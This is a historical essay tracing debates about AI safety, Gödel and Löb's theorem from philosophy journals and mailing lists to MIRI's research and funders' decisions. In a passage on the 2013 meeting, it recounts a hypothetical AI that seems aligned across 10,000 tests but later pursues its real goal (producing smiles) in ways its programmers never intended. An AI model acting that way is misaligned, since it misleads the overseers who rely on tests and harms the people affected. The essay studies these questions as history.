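Much of the argument over superintelligent machines took place outside universities. People argued on mailing lists, then on blogs and forums, and only later in papers. Readers can use their messages to trace an argument from one place to the next and see who brought it there, but it is harder to tell whether the argument changed what anyone did.

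### From philosophy journals to a research institute

| Venue | Years of the main exchanges | Main question | Who brought it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy journals and *Psyche* | 1961–1996 | Does Gödel's theorem show that minds are not machines? | Lucas and Penrose |
| Extropians list | 1997–2002 | Can a program match human thought? | Marttila and Finney |
| SL4 and the AGI lists | 2001–2009 | Can an AI trust a new version of itself? | Yudkowsky |
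| Blogs and LessWrong | 2006–2013 | Must anyone prove an AI safe? | Legg, Goertzel and Yudkowsky |
| MIRI's workshops and papers | From 2012 | How could an AI approve its successor? | Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Christiano and Fallenstein |

A few people connected these discussions. Finney pointed the Extropians list to the online symposium on Penrose. Wei Dai, Clark and Yudkowsky all argued on that list in the 1990s and on SL4 in the 2000s. The Institute created LessWrong, and by the time the Institute began holding research workshops, its founder, Yudkowsky, had been discussing these theorems in public for more than ten years.

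The path from Penrose to Löb's theorem is less direct than it appears in the table. Yudkowsky raised the 2004 question because of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, about two years after he stopped believing that consciousness is noncomputable. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that in late 2002, around the time he gave up that belief, he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals, decided they would have been disastrous, and stopped trying to build an AI until he knew how to make it safe. He does not mention Gödel or consciousness in that account. Some of the newer debate's participants and its familiarity with logic came from the older debate, but the problem it addressed did not.

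### What "provably Friendly" meant

In his 2010 essay on the "scary idea", Goertzel understood the Institute to be saying that developers must prove an AI safe before they build it. Readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had asked for that. One replied that Yudkowsky wanted proofs mainly for a later stage, when the AI itself would prove that a change to its program preserved its values. Yudkowsky had indeed written of a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications".

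Proving that an AI will do no harm is much harder than proving that its next version will keep the same goal, because it requires a definition of harm and a model of the world. For the proof about goals, an AI can reason about what two programs do on a computer chip.

But designers cannot leave all the proving to the machine, because they need reason to believe that the first version will require the right proofs. Some people also asked for more than Yudkowsky did. Michael Wilson, for example, preferred a formal proof of Friendliness itself. Goertzel may have misread Yudkowsky, but he was answering a demand that others made.

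The confusion continued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, from about January 2013, in which Kaj Sotala and a co-author described the Institute as hoping to find a perfect theory and then turn it into a safe AI. They expected a team with messier methods to finish first, and wanted someone to prepare imperfect safety measures for that team's machine. If a perfect theory had a 10% chance of success, they would rather have a 40% chance of developing a method that offered a 40% promise of safety, which comes to 16% overall.

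Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to keep small risks from adding up over many self-modifications, and that Friendly AI was not about "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept". He had seen many safety ideas whose inventors thought they might have a 40% chance of working, and he gave them no chance at all. If he was right, the 16% was in fact close to zero and the comparison favoured the theory.

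His reply clarified what "provably" meant but did not end the dispute. Sotala and his co-author worried about who would finish first, and a rival team could ignore a requirement that the AI do the proving as easily as a requirement that its designers do it.

### Why the builders and the Institute disagreed

Legg wrote against provable Friendliness in 2006. Goertzel, who had been the Institute's director of research, made the demand for proof the main target of his 2010 essay. Their criticism does not by itself show that the argument over proof drove the Institute and the AGI builders apart.

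Yudkowsky had decided to stop and work on safety first about four years before Legg's posts, which suggests an earlier cause. He recalled that he too had once argued that a cautious project would lose to a careless one. He came to think that people who said this could vividly imagine a rival beating them, but not a mistake of their own that killed everyone. When Legg objected in 2008 that solving Friendliness first would take too long, neither he nor the reader who answered him relied on a theorem. The reader wrote that there was no point in arriving faster unless the plan led to a good outcome.

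By 2012 the two sides agreed on a good deal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser said he thought they both believed that AGI was likely within the century, that it might threaten human survival, and that a good result would take careful effort. He suspected that their real disagreement was about how to reason. He favored building an AI that approximates ideal probability theory as closely as a real computer can. Goertzel answered that the arguments for that ideal assume unlimited computing power and so do not apply to real minds. His own system used probability alongside several other methods.

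This disagreement closely resembles the one about proof. In both cases, the Institute thought the best guide to design was an ideal that no real machine could fully meet, and Goertzel doubted that such an ideal was much use. A theorem about the limits of proof could give him another reason for doubt, but he would have doubted it anyway.

Money and reputation may also have mattered. Goertzel chaired an AGI company, Novamente. Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that an AGI researcher lost status by saying "I'm not ready to write code", and that some builders had raised venture capital by promising returns in five years. A company that had made such a promise would struggle to wait for someone to solve an open problem in logic. But Yudkowsky was on one side of the dispute, so his account of the builders' motives is not strong evidence.

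Not every builder was hostile. In a 2011 exchange, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, defended the Institute to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as telling other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". The argument over proof probably worsened an existing split over whether to build first or understand first.

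### From the 2004 question to a research programme

In 2004 Yudkowsky asked how a machine could trust a new verifier as strong as its own. His talk at the Singularity Summit in 2011 was largely about the same problem, and in 2013 he and Herreshoff published their paper on it. One could read this work as a single research programme spanning the decade.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute by then, described a less continuous history. In 2013 he and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and MIRI (2014) published a transcript. Muehlhauser said that the Institute had spent most of its history on strategy research, community building and rationality training, which other organisations had since taken over. He had come to favour technical research at the beginning of 2013.

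His reasons were that nobody else seemed likely to make the technical progress, and that some facts about strategy might come to light only when people tried to design a safe AI. He also said that technical problems attracted very able people more easily than strategy did and interested academics more. None of these reasons involves Löb's theorem, and most would apply equally well to another hard mathematical problem.

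Yudkowsky's reasons had more to do with self-improvement. He expected only about 10% of the work on Friendly AI to go into getting its goals right, and the other 90% into designing the rest of the machine so that the goals still worked as it improved itself. This estimate helps explain why MIRI gave so much attention to trust between one version and the next before anyone knew what goals the first version should have.

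Steinhardt questioned this emphasis at the start of the meeting. He did not think reflection, meaning a machine's reasoning about itself, was widely accepted as an important problem in AI. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Nor did he think safety had to be part of a design from the beginning, since engineers could add it later with more technical research.

Amodei asked whether an AI would be unsafe if it contained a part that nobody fully understood, such as a vision system that had learned from data. Yudkowsky said he could accept most such parts if they only helped the AI form beliefs, because a false belief leads to failed predictions, which the rest of the system can notice. An error in a goal doesn't produce failed predictions, so he wanted rigour wherever the system chose its actions or changed its own code.

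Yudkowsky also disagreed with Steinhardt and Amodei about how far tests could be trusted. He imagined an AI whose goal is to make people smile. In 10,000 tests it makes them happy, because it has no other way to make them smile. Later it becomes able to produce smiles directly and stops making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei found such a machine implausibly brittle, because anything that knew enough about people to make them smile would know the difference between a smile and happiness. Yudkowsky agreed that it would know, but argued that the programmers were the ones who were mistaken, because they had seen only its behaviour and did not know its goal.

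He was less attached to formal logic than his critics supposed. He thought ordinary logic was a bad fit for the outside world and, like Fallenstein, hoped for proofs about how an AI reasons, not about the world itself.

Near the end, Steinhardt suggested that the Löbian obstacle might matter because it was a difficulty any solution would probably have to face. Yudkowsky said that this was "totally not" what it was. Steinhardt answered that he then did not know why Yudkowsky cared about it, and Yudkowsky began his reply by saying how crisp the problem was. A crisp problem is one that people can state exactly and know when they have solved. That is a good reason to start with the Löbian obstacle, but it does not show that every safe AI must overcome it.

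The 2004 question gave MIRI an early, well-defined problem, but it was not the main reason MIRI took up technical research. MIRI was already moving from proof towards probability when it published its work on logical induction in 2016. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the research very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgement was about how fast AI was advancing and does not settle whether the Löbian obstacle had been a good place to start.

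### Why old objections kept returning

In the LessWrong discussion *AI reflection problem*, one participant complained about "how horribly our knowledge is organized". The Institute considered the problem critical, yet anyone who wanted to learn about it had to "read 7 year old sl4 posts". People who had spent years on decision theory had not come across ideas that somebody else already understood.

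In the same discussion, the original poster had to rewrite the opening post after a reader pointed out Wei Dai's answer from 2004. Another participant proposed a machine in which a fixed program searches for better versions of a second program and never changes itself. Goertzel had published a similar design, GOLEM, in 2010, but nobody mentioned it. Someone wondered whether Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had solved the problem and were "keeping mum". At the 2013 meeting, describing the open problems was still on Yudkowsky's to-do list, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

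Better archives would have helped, but even arguments published in philosophy journals were made again later. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." In 1995, Moravec had his robot use almost the same device against Penrose. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that the program behind human arithmetic might be too complex for people ever to construct its Gödel sentence. Chalmers raised a very similar difficulty in 1995.

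Some of the objections had not really been answered. Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether Wei Dai's solution worked, so a newcomer who reopened the question was not ignoring a settled result.

Papers from outside the community show a similar mixture. Alfonseca and colleagues published their theorem several years after people on internet forums had worked out the standard reply to it, but they tried to preempt that reply. Jilk knew that the essence of his result was not new, but by working it out in full he gave later critics an exact argument to examine.

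Yudkowsky described a different obstacle at the 2013 meeting. On a visit to MIT, he had talked to someone working on a formal language that might have been able to reason about itself. The conversation soon turned to why anyone would want an AI's goals to stay the same. People there expected to build machines the way they would raise children, and thought the machines would go their own way and make the galaxy wonderful. A well-organised archive of results about Löb's theorem would not have persuaded someone who saw no need for stable goals.

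### What funders took from the arguments

In 2011, Karnofsky thought the logical work depended on too many assumptions. Tallinn had told him that a machine able to rewrite its own code might have harmful side effects that were very hard to rule out, and that the Institute was therefore developing a decision theory for machines that reason about themselves. Karnofsky replied that this work would matter only if AI became extremely powerful very suddenly by rewriting its own code. He could imagine an AI that worked more like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Amodei, who also took part, doubted that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply at all to what happened.

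Karnofsky's opinion of AI risk changed greatly over the next few years. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he included the importance of the risk, and singled out the problem of giving an AI the right values. The theorems seem to have had little influence on this change. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) bases its case on the power that intelligence has given people over other species, the speed of machines, and the damage a capable system could do by pursuing a badly chosen goal.

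Formal proof still had a place in that report, which listed verification among the topics on which the Future of Life Institute was inviting proposals. But verification was now one of many topics, alongside computer security, law and economics. The institute had received $10 million from Elon Musk to give to researchers, when MIRI's budget was about $1 million a year. Steinhardt and Amodei had become scientific advisers to the funder, and they recommended work on machines that learn values and estimate their own uncertainty accurately.

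Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, kept a copy of the encyclopedia article about Lucas and Penrose, printed on 1 June 2016. The copy was probably made for a history of AI forecasts by Muehlhauser (2016), who had left MIRI to work for the funder. He wanted to know whether he would have seen through the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s, so he read some sceptics of the time, including the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser was not persuaded, and asked why a machine couldn't be intelligent without violating the theorem if a brain can.

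Muehlhauser was looking into past scepticism about AI. He did not assess Lucas's argument and mentioned it only as something that a longer study might examine. His list of sources includes the encyclopedia article, but it also includes an article comparing a Samsung phone with computers of the 1950s, so the article's inclusion is weak evidence that it mattered to his study. There is no sign that the Gödelian argument affected the funder's estimate of the risk.

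### Deep learning and the missing conversations

The rise of deep learning probably did more than any theorem to change what AI risk researchers studied. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky replied that the newer networks were less mysterious than the old ones and that people in the field now liked systems with theoretical justifications and "transparent internals", and Steinhardt agreed. Both were wrong about where the field was going, since developers still cannot explain most of what the leading networks do.

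By 2016, deep learning was central to the funder's thinking. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10% chance that AI would bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within 20 years. He relied heavily on discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and another AI researcher, Chris Olah. Among other examples, he cited an image-recognition contest in which the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained person. He noted that researchers had found it hard to combine such systems with logical reasoning. An agent that acts only on proofs was starting to look like a poor model of the machines people would build.

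Yudkowsky's concern about opaque machines did not depend on such agents. A network that does well on every test for reasons nobody understands is a better example of what worried him than most AI programs of 2004. Deep learning therefore made his story about the smiles more relevant, although it made the Löbian obstacle seem less urgent.

Funding also shaped the field, though people still argue about how. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* contends that Open Philanthropy and its allies held badly mistaken views about when powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these views determined where the money went. The post invites readers to refute this claim. If it is right, a few donors' beliefs may explain more about the field than any mailing-list argument.

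Surviving documents probably make the mailing lists look more important than they were. Muehlhauser found this problem in a collection of 65 forecasts about AI. Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists who wrote to lists such as SL4 and Extropians or kept in touch with people who did. Another 23 came from one series of interviews, most of which appeared on LessWrong. Contractors working with MIRI had collected the forecasts, and he thought people with other contacts, in machine learning for instance, might have found quite different ones.

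The same bias affects any history of these arguments. List members left thousands of messages, while people who made decisions often talked in private. Karnofsky wrote that his view of when AI might transform the world came from "a large number of undocumented conversations". He and Tallinn edited the notes of their telephone call. Steinhardt added a disclaimer to the 2013 transcript saying that some of his remarks about the Löbian obstacle were attempts to understand Yudkowsky, not his own beliefs. A machine-learning researcher who heard about AI risk from a colleague over lunch and decided to work on it or ignore it may have left no record.
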